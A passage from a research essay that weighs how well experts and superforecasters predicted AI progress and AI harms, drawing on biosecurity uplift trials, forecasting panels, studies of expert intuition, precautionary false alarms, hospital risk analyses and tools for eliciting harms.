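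The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but their two medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.33, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. Dividing one median by the other is crude, because individual virologists may have had quite different ratios in mind. Their largest mistake was expecting 30% of beginners to succeed without AI, more than four times the true figure. After years of doing this work, they may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

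Superforecasters' advantage over virologists on this kind of question is less certain. With only 17 virologists, the difference between virologists' and everyone else's forecasts for the AI group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), and the other comparisons between groups were weaker. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew their samples at random, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the draws.

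Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on twelve questions about the trial. Of the fifteen most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If accuracy had nothing to do with a person's group, there would be less than a 2% chance of finding no virologists among the fifteen. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the differences in accuracy between groups. But Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of fifteen was arbitrary, and all twelve questions came from a single trial.

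After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters took a second survey. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, thirty did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The starting figure of 0.3% is odd because o3 had already matched the top virologists by the time of this survey, and the experts in the earlier study had said that would raise the risk to 1.5%. The figure matches the earlier panel's unconditional forecast, even though this survey asked about a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were not identical, and some members may not have known about o3's score. People may also find a hypothetical test result more alarming than a real one.

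### The same models on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also gave AI to beginners, but their participants worked only at a computer. They worked through eight sets of biology questions and problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. The models were from the same generation as the ones Active Site used and included o3.

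This time, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The models alone often did better than beginners did with their help, so the beginners weren't using the models as well as they could have.

The trial also has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did all the written tests, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. Everybody knew whether they were supposed to have AI, and a few found some of the questions online. But these weaknesses can't easily explain a fourfold gain, and the contrast with the laboratory fits what Active Site's participants reported. A chatbot can answer a written question, but in a laboratory somebody has to carry out the answer by hand and notice when it is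 going wrong.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run LEAP, a regular survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It goes to AI researchers, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered. Most of the survey's questions are about later years, but some outcomes are already known.

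In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, which was about five years earlier than forecast. One reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five, so each problem was worth almost seven points.

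The panel also underestimated the pace of progress on a measure used by the evaluation group METR, the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Length here means the time a skilled person takes to do the task. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, experts expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

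In that survey, superforecasters no longer looked more cautious than experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, whereas experts said 2030. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had, though from a lower starting point. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected much slower AI progress than the experts did, but that gap seems to have depended on the time and the questions, and it may not last.

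The largest surprise was in mathematics. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A 60% forecast has a fairly low squared gap of 0.16 if the event happens, but someone who planned around 2040 would have been badly unprepared. More than a thousand AI researchers who answered a different survey in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054.

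Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, also looked at AI use. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had previously argued that AI was advancing quickly, so his list isn't a random sample.

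### Forecasters who were not too slow

Some other forecasters were much better at predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a public survey about what would happen by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for a test of machine learning research, too low for a test of computer use and much too low for one of hacking skills. Their forecast for a well-known programming test was too high, at 88% when the best result was 80.9%.

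Most of the respondents had found the survey through a newsletter and social media accounts about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their expectation of rapid progress improved their scores because progress was rapid that year, but would have lowered them if progress had been slow.

Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Levermore (2023) scored a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Their forecasts implied that AI would be able to do about nine of them by early 2023, and Levermore counted ten. AI progressed faster than they forecast at writing text and code, but slower at playing computer games and in robotics. For example, they gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fold laundry as well as a person by then, but it still could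 not.

The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% for every task. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, but not which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by answering 31% for each. Levermore's method rounded the probabilities in a way that probably made the researchers' score a little worse than it should have been.

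### Too late on tests, too early in the laboratory

The institute's forecasters mostly expected AI to pass tests later than it did and to be more useful to beginners in a laboratory than it was. The evidence for the first error is fairly strong, because the error appears in the tournament, the biosecurity study and the panel, among both experts and superforecasters. But all three surveys covered the same few years of unusually fast progress, so they are weaker evidence than three surveys from different decades would be.

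The evidence for the second error comes from one trial of beginners, in which only nine people succeeded. Beginners may not be the people to worry about most, since a trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and could need less help to do something dangerous. METR (2026), in a post by one of the people who ran the trial, adds that such experiments might underestimate what AI can do in the real world. Many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and 40% of those who had AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

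Forecasters underestimated how much companies would earn from AI and how much people would use it at work, so they were not generally too early about its practical effects. In Epoch AI's survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. A higher rating is not a measured effect, since a company may raise it because its tests can't rule the danger out. The trial contradicts the narrower belief that a model which outscores virologists on written tests will let a beginner do a virologist's work.

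The experts in the biosecurity study thought that AI would reach the virology score after 2030 and that this would multiply the risk of an epidemic by five. If the score came early but means less than they supposed, the first error pushes their estimate for 2028 down and the second pushes it up. Their overall estimate could therefore be about right even though both assumptions were wrong, and nobody could detect the errors from that estimate alone.

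Another trial with newer models would help separate the errors. Active Site intends to repeat its experiment, and METR recommends running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running, and the models it tested are now far behind the best.

After seeing the 2025 results, the institute's forecasters predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They also said that if 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7%. They may have overcorrected. Most of them had just greatly overestimated how useful AI would be in the laboratory, but they had a longer record of underestimating how fast the models improve.

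## Why some warnings were accurate and others were not

The virologists who overestimated beginners knew laboratory work better than almost anyone else in the survey, so experience evidently makes people reliable about some things and not others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when experience makes judgement reliable. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who make excellent snap judgements, while Kahneman had mostly run experiments in which intuition goes wrong. They expected many disagreements but found few.

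"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. Certain signs must reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back, partly from signs that were not yet in the medical literature. A stock trader gets feedback every day, but stock prices already reflect what the public knows, so she can learn little from that feedback.

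Feedback can also mislead. Early in the twentieth century, one doctor often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he spread the disease with his unwashed hands.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can't tell by introspection whether a hunch comes from skill. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman felt that he could predict how each officer candidate would do in training and in combat. His assessments proved nearly worthless when compared with the training school's figures, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

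Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau listed professions whose experienced members perform well and others whose members perform badly. Astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges were among those who performed well. Psychiatrists and intelligence analysts were among those who performed badly, which counts against Østergaard and the NCSC. But physicians were on both lists, and most professionals are probably skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others. A psychiatrist may recognise mania within minutes and still be bad at predicting who will have it next year.

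The best-known test of experts on large political events is Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock followed 284 experts for about twenty years. For each event, they rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, as the economist Jason Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*. For an election, the outcomes might be that the government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger. WNYC Studios' *The guessing game* reports more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 28,000 forecasts. The counts probably differ because each forecast contained three ratings.

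Kahneman and Klein report that the experts Tetlock studied were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting political events far in advance. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, judges them slightly more favorably because other people did worse, though simple algorithms still beat the experts. Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' failure to the task, which they call "simply impossible" because history is too complex to forecast. That claim is too strong for shorter periods, over which superforecasters do well.

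In a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, a mechanical rule was more accurate than the professionals in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in eight. But building such a rule requires many similar past cases, which don't exist for a harm that has never happened.

Nobody can have trained intuition about the whole of a new harm, but an expert may have had good feedback on parts of it. A psychiatrist has watched many delusions grow and fade. A security researcher who attacks a chatbot sees within seconds whether the attack worked, and a teacher finds out every few weeks what her students learned from their exercises. Teachers get much worse feedback on cheating, because they see only the cheating they catch. Hardly anyone gets useful practice at predicting how millions of people will use a new product.

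These conditions apply to intuition, but a warning can also come from reasoning. Greshake and colleagues worked out what a model might do with hidden instructions and then tested it. Østergaard, a psychiatrist, had a "gut feeling" instead. He had years of practice with patients but almost no experience with the effects of chatbots on them.

### A forecast of harm as a chain

A forecast of how many people a system will harm depends on four quantities, and different experts know different ones. Suppose that the pharmacist from the earlier example wants to estimate how many adults her medicines chatbot will poison in its first year by failing to add up the paracetamol in their cold remedies. She needs to know:

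- how many people meet the hazard (say that 2 million people ask what to take for a cold)
- what share of them are vulnerable (5%, or 100,000, are taking two remedies that contain paracetamol)
- how often the chatbot behaves harmfully towards them (it overlooks the overlap for 2% of them, or 2,000)
- how often nothing else stops the harm (2.5% of those, or 50, don't read the packet and take a dangerous dose)

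The forecast is the product of the four:

2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.025 = 50

A tenfold error in any one of the four estimates makes the forecast wrong by a factor of ten. If the chatbot overlooks the overlap for 20% of people, its advice will poison 500, even though the pharmacist's other three estimates were right. If only 200,000 people ask, its advice will poison five, and her warning will look like a false alarm.

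Unrelated errors partly cancel out. If an expert multiplies estimates for four links in a chain of events, and each is typically wrong by a factor of three, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine (3 to the power of √4). It would be wrong by a factor of 81 only if all four errors went in the same direction.

The links can also affect one another. Suppose her 5% comes from a survey of everyone with a cold, but people who take two remedies are twice as likely to consult the chatbot. They then make up about 9.5% of those who ask, and the forecast rises from 50 to 95. Something similar may happen with psychosis, since Buck and Maheux found that young adults at elevated risk were more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support. (The chain also counts people who would have poisoned themselves without a chatbot, so she would have to subtract the base rate to find the extra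 cases.)

Clinicians know most about who is vulnerable, and they know something about what stops a harm because they see which mistakes families and colleagues catch. Teachers have similar knowledge of students, at least when it comes to learning. Security researchers can provoke a system to find out what it can do, but not how often it will do it. Developers can measure that frequency with tests, and they are usually the only ones who can count the users. Domain experts outside the company therefore have to guess how many people are exposed, which is probably one reason so few of them say how large a harm will be.

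Some earlier warnings were wrong about something outside the expert's field. Hinton understood neural networks but not how much radiologists do besides reading scans. Chesney and Citron, who are lawyers, were right that convincing fakes would become easy to make, but they seem to have overestimated how many voters a fake would sway.

The virologists don't fit this pattern, because their largest mistake was about their own laboratories. Perhaps they had plenty of feedback from watching students who were being taught, but had rarely seen a complete beginner struggle alone.

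### Fifteen warnings compared

The table applies the five tests to the main warnings about AI. It omits forecasts of test scores and general rankings of risks, which are not about a particular harm. "Unclear" means the evidence is too thin or conflicting to decide.

| Warning | Outcome | Mechanism | People affected | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will replace radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | No | Partly | No | No | No |
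| Doctors will lose skills (Cabitza and colleagues, 2017) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated |
| A deepfake will decide an election (Chesney and Citron, 2018) | No known case | Partly | Unclear | Not stated | No known case |
| Fake sex videos will mostly target women (Chesney and Citron, 2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Criminals will use synthetic voices for fraud (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
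| AI will automate hacking and tailor phishing emails (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Too early | Not stated |
| People will rely too much on chatbots that seem human (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021) | Yes | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cheating will surge (teachers, 2022–23) | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Too early | Not stated |
| Students will learn less (New York's schools, 2023) | Probably | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
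| Hidden instructions will take over AI assistants (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chatbots will feed delusions (Østergaard, 2023) | Probably | Partly | Mostly | Not stated | Not stated |
| A headline-making prompt injection attack is close (Willison, 2023 onwards) | Not yet | Unclear | Unclear | Too early | Not stated |
| AI will increase cyberattacks within two years (NCSC, January 2024) | Unclear | Partly | Not stated | Unclear | Not stated |
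| AI will increase attacks by improving old techniques (NCSC, May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| AI will transform cyberattacks within months (Five Eyes, June 2026) | Probably | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

Nine of the fifteen warnings were right, or probably right, about the outcome. Eight gave some idea of when the harm would come, and three of those were right about the timing. Two of those three came from intelligence agencies in 2025 and 2026, when much of the evidence was already available. Only two warnings implied how large the harm would be, and neither has come true.

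Nine in fifteen can't be treated as a general success rate for expert warnings, because most of these warnings are famous, which makes them a poor sample. They also aren't independent, since three groups wrote two each. Another checker could reasonably change several of the entries.

With so few cases, an explanation can easily fit by luck. If five explanations each independently had a one-in-five chance of seeming to fit, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The explanations below are therefore closer to hypotheses than findings.

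### What the accurate warnings had in common

Many of the accurate warnings, such as those about lost learning and fake sex videos, were based on human weaknesses known long before AI. The warnings about elections and cheating relied on shakier assumptions about how easily voters change their minds and what had been stopping students from cheating. So a supposed weakness seems to be a good basis for a warning only if somebody has measured it. The warning about doctors' skills is harder to classify, because decades of research on automation supported it but the evidence is still divided.

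Describing a specific mechanism does not make a warning more likely to come true. Chesney and Citron described in detail how a deepfake could be released on the eve of an election, but no deepfake is known to have decided an election. Østergaard also proposed a specific mechanism, which was only partly right. Each added detail is another thing that can be wrong, so specific warnings should fail more often than vague ones, other things being equal. They are still more useful to a company that has to act on them.

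A warning is much more likely to be accurate if someone has already made the mechanism work, as Greshake and colleagues did with Bing. Hands-on use of a product also seems to make people accurate about what it can do, and Østergaard had at least tried ChatGPT before he wrote about it. But using a product teaches people little about what everyone else will do with it. Hinton had helped to invent the technology he was talking about, and Willison knows AI tools very well, yet both were wrong about timing.

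People also adapt to threats, which probably explains more of the table than anything else. Capable people were trying to prevent the hacking and election fakes that experts warned about. Microsoft patched the EchoLeak vulnerability, and fact-checkers monitored the election campaigns.

The harms that met less resistance often fell on people who couldn't see them or couldn't stop them. The Turkish students overestimated how much they had learned. People with delusions often don't realise they are ill, and a woman can do little to stop a stranger from making a fake picture of her. For any new warning, this suggests asking who would notice the harm and whether they could do anything about it. But the pattern is much easier to see after the event, and it needs testing on warnings whose outcomes are still unknown.

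An incentive to warn too often is weak evidence that a warning is false. Preamble sells protection against prompt injection, and an intelligence agency probably gets more blame for missing an attack than for warning of one that never comes, so both have this incentive. Yet Preamble was right about the flaw, while teachers, who had nothing to sell, seem to have been wrong about cheating in the first year. An obvious motive is still a reason to check a warning more carefully.

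### Warnings about older technologies

Older technologies offer more cases and more time to see how each turned out. The best-known collection is the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). The first volume had 14 case studies, and the second added 20, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. In every case in the first volume, somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted on it in time. These cases show that ignoring a correct warning can be disastrous, but they can't show how often warnings are correct, because the editors chose cases in which the warning had been correct.

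The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner looked for some in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume. They checked 88 alleged false alarms against scientific reviews. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still uncertain. Most of the rest were alarms on which no regulator had acted, or cases where the critics had considered only one of several dangers. Only four met their definition of a regulatory false positive: the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of maize and the American swine flu scare of 1976.

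In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine and some people died as a result of the programme, but the epidemic did not occur.

The experts' theories all suggested that a pandemic was due. One was that major epidemics came every eleven years, which was based on only the two intervals between the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another was that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Flu specialists had a lot of experience with flu but very little with pandemics, so they lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential. One member of the advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee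 never seriously discussed the idea. Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that vaccinating everyone was the wrong decision, given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic could have killed.

Precaution's apparently excellent record of four false positives in 88 cases depends heavily on how a false positive is defined. One of the 88 cases is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner don't count the claim as a false positive because no government restricted the vaccine, but it was plainly a false alarm, and for a time fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

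Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier publication of Hansen and Tickner's analysis labels many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody has demonstrated any harm. He says it treats regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, for instance, and that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such criteria. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they maintain that genuine false positives are rare. They also suspect that some companies deliberately call real risks false alarms, and cite leaked documents showing that companies recruited scientists to cast doubt on hazards.

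Both the review and the agency's collection of ignored warnings rely on selected cases. Critics of regulation had picked most of the review's 88 cases as their best examples of overreaction, so it is significant that so many of the risks were real or unresolved. But because nobody has counted all the warnings from which the critics chose, neither source can show what share of warnings is false.

Conservation scientists have come closer to a fair test, because they publish their lists before they know the outcomes. Every year since 2009, a panel led by William Sutherland has chosen 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the first list and found that 11 of the 15 issues had become at least moderately important. Five of these, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects,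 and the other six had had moderate effects. Of the remaining four issues, one had had a small effect and three had not emerged.

That is a better record than most of the AI warnings have, but it is also an easier test. The organisers assessed their own work. They judged the issues partly by how much scientists and journalists had written about them, which doesn't show whether an issue is harmful. Synthetic meat, for example, may well turn out to be good for wildlife. They also didn't check the issues that the panel had rejected. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues), 26 people chose 15 issues from 96. If the rejected issues turn out to matter as often as the chosen ones, the panel's judgement will have added nothing.

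Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence that the participants' expertise was related to the topics they chose over ten years, which is weak evidence against the idea that experts mostly warn about their own subject. In 2016 the panel warned about unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements have since partly averted, according to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025). Someone who checked only whether the damage occurred might have marked that warning as wrong.

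### What hospital staff overlook

Hospitals have the most direct comparisons between experts' lists of possible harms and recorded incidents. In a failure mode and effects analysis, staff go through a process step by step and list what could go wrong. Teams at two English hospitals each did this for the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared their lists with the hospitals' own incident reports.

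Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they missed were doses that patients should have received but didn't, the most common problem in the reports. The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, and the teams met in 2009, so the teams had overlooked a problem that was already happening in their own hospitals.

The teams also expected worse harm than the reports described, mostly scoring severity between five and seven out of ten, while the reports of matching incidents recorded minor harm or none. They expected most failures at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected a repeat about once a year. The difference in frequency is weak evidence of exaggeration, since staff don't report every mistake. The difference in severity is harder to explain by underreporting, because people are presumably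 more likely to report a mistake that seriously hurts someone. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst that each failure could do.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), a later study, has a similar result. A team of seven listed 36 possible failures in radiotherapy for lung cancer. The list covered 25 of the 38 incidents (66%) that staff at the centre had reported over two years. Of the 13 it didn't cover, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times.

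Which risks are identified also depends on who makes the list and how. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had two matched groups of five people examine the same blood-thinning service on the same day, using different methods. One group found 61 risks and the other 72, and fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the problems that earlier investigations and staff interviews had found.

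All three studies are small, and the two that used incident reports depend on what staff chose to report. But both of these found that experts were better at imagining dramatic mistakes than at noticing omissions, such as a missed dose or appointment. The warnings about AI may also overlook omissions. None of the fifteen in the table is about something an AI system fails to do, such as a chatbot not telling someone who asks about chest pain to call an ambulance.

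## Methods for collecting and weighting expert judgments

Several methods can help people find harms that don't come to mind first, such as the missed doses that the hospital teams overlooked. Experts still have to estimate how likely each harm is, somebody has to combine their estimates, and a company then has to decide whether to act.

### Finding possible harms

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, the people planning a project, such as a medicines chatbot, imagine that it has already failed and privately write down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts that might otherwise sound disloyal. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the experiment measured the number and kinds of reasons people gave, not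 whether they were correct.

In failure mode and effects analysis, the method the hospital teams used, people usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Suppose the chatbot occasionally tells someone who has taken an overdose to sleep it off (scored 10, 2 and 2) and often gets brand names slightly wrong (scored 2, 5 and 4). Both products are 40, and a team that ranks failures by the product would treat them as equally urgent, so it is safer to look at severity separately.

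This kind of analysis also starts from failures, so it can miss harm from a system that works, such as a chatbot that writes a flawless essay for a student. Omissions are easier to catch. Chemical engineers use a related method of applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each step of a process. A team that applied "no" to a chatbot's answer about chest pain would consider what happens if the chatbot doesn't mention an ambulance.

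Experts can also write scenarios, which are short stories about particular people. A story about a tired parent asking about a child's fever at three in the morning might have helped the pharmacist's company foresee the adult doses given to small children. But a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and relations then to break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations could also have broken off without an invasion. Scenarios are therefore better for finding harms than for judging how likely they are.

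### Software that suggests harms

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that builds a grid. Each row is a group of people an AI system might affect, and each column is a way the system might misbehave. For each cell, the tool writes the start of a story, such as one about a qualified job applicant whom the system has marked as unqualified. Crowdworkers and a language model then complete the story by describing the harm.

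For five AI systems, including one for loans and one for diagnosing disease, 98 crowdworkers and the model GPT-3 wrote 4,113 descriptions of possible harms. Only 7% were nonsense or described no harm. The combined descriptions covered more kinds of harm than those from either source alone. For a system that moderates online posts, the combined set averaged 18.5 kinds of harm per affected group, compared with 13.9 for people and 12.9 for the model. However, this comparison favors the combined set, which had six descriptions per cell, while each source alone had three.

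Buçinca and colleagues also showed the results to nine professionals who work on responsible AI. All nine found plausible harms in the results that they doubted they would have thought of. One, for example, had forgotten about the stress on human content moderators. Some worried that a team would now have to sort through hundreds of harms. Some wanted teams to think for themselves before seeing the tool's list, which a team can easily do by writing its own list first. The tool covers only harms from an AI system's misbehaviour, so it leaves out harms caused by fraudsters or students using a system that works correctly.

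Farsight is a tool that helps people writing prompts for a language model by showing them news reports of related incidents and suggesting possible uses, affected people and harms. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested it on 42 employees of a large technology company. Participants first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then practised on another product using either Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

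Participants who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than the first time, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The written guide made almost no difference. Most participants began with ways the system could fail before the practice, but afterwards more of them began with who would use it and for what. This change is useful because many of the warnings that proved wrong misjudged what people would do.

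Seven raters with experience in responsible AI rated the extra harms as no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Ratings this noisy could hide a real change in quality. Wang and colleagues say that, ideally, experts in the relevant fields or people likely to suffer the harms would have done the rating.

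The third tool looks for past incidents that could happen again. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) matched AI products with past incidents by comparing features such as the technology, users and setting, and the wording of their descriptions. For an email marketing tool, their system found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while a search based on wording alone found one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge.

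GPT-4o rated the system's choice as better in 86% of 246 such comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o also produced the relevance scores used to train the system. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring.

In a separate study, 21 people rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no comparison group, and people often prefer their second draft.

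Tang and colleagues repeated the first test on products from the twenty months after their original data ended, and GPT-4o still picked the system's choice in 85% of cases. This shows that the system can find incidents that seem relevant to newer products, but it doesn't show that similar harms later occurred with those products.

None of these studies checked whether the suggested harms later occurred. Neither did *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, which trained language models on news reports and judged their output by qualities such as coherence and plausibility. The RiskLens data would allow a rough check. Researchers could have the system list harms for products launched before November 2024, using only the incidents recorded by then, and look for matches among the 1,688 incidents added later. A tool that searches past incidents will probably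 do worst on harms with few recorded cases, where expert warnings matter most.

### Delphi and IDEA

When experts estimate probabilities together in a meeting, the first confident speaker may influence everyone else. The Delphi method, which researchers at the American think tank RAND developed in the 1950s, prevents this by keeping answers anonymous. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make private estimates, talk with each other, and then make private estimates again.

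| Stage | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts answer privately and give reasons | Investigate: experts research the question and answer privately |
| 2 | Organisers send everyone the anonymous answers and reasons | Discuss: experts see the anonymous answers and talk them over with a facilitator |
| 3 | Experts may revise their answers | Estimate: experts give a second private answer |
| 4 | Organisers repeat stages 2 and 3 until answers settle or the planned rounds end | Aggregate: organisers combine the second answers, usually by averaging |

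Under IDEA, each expert estimates a quantity, such as the number of overdoses, by giving the lowest plausible figure, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from choosing a number and then defending it. The discussion often reveals that experts have understood the question differently. For example, one pharmacist may have counted only deaths, while another counted every call to a poison centre.

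Unlike IDEA, Delphi studies often aim for agreement, which can be misleading. In an early Delphi experiment, published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a certain amount. The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the end, the highest was about twice the lowest, but no such attack ever took place, so nobody could check whether the experts had converged on the right answer.

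The IDEA protocol has better evidence. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 future measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both. But reefs have years of past data, which new AI harms lack.

### A Delphi study of 272 AI experts

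*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study on the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository. The 272 experts answered in September 2025, saw one another's anonymous answers and comments, and could revise their own in October and again in November. About 79% completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no further safeguards against AI's risks, then assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective measures. This is better than asking for a single rating because an expert can express the view that a risk will probably do little harm but might do a great deal.

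Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical measures, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 were still above 5%.

These figures depend heavily on the severity scale. It covers ten kinds of harm, and two of them show the difficulty:

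| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

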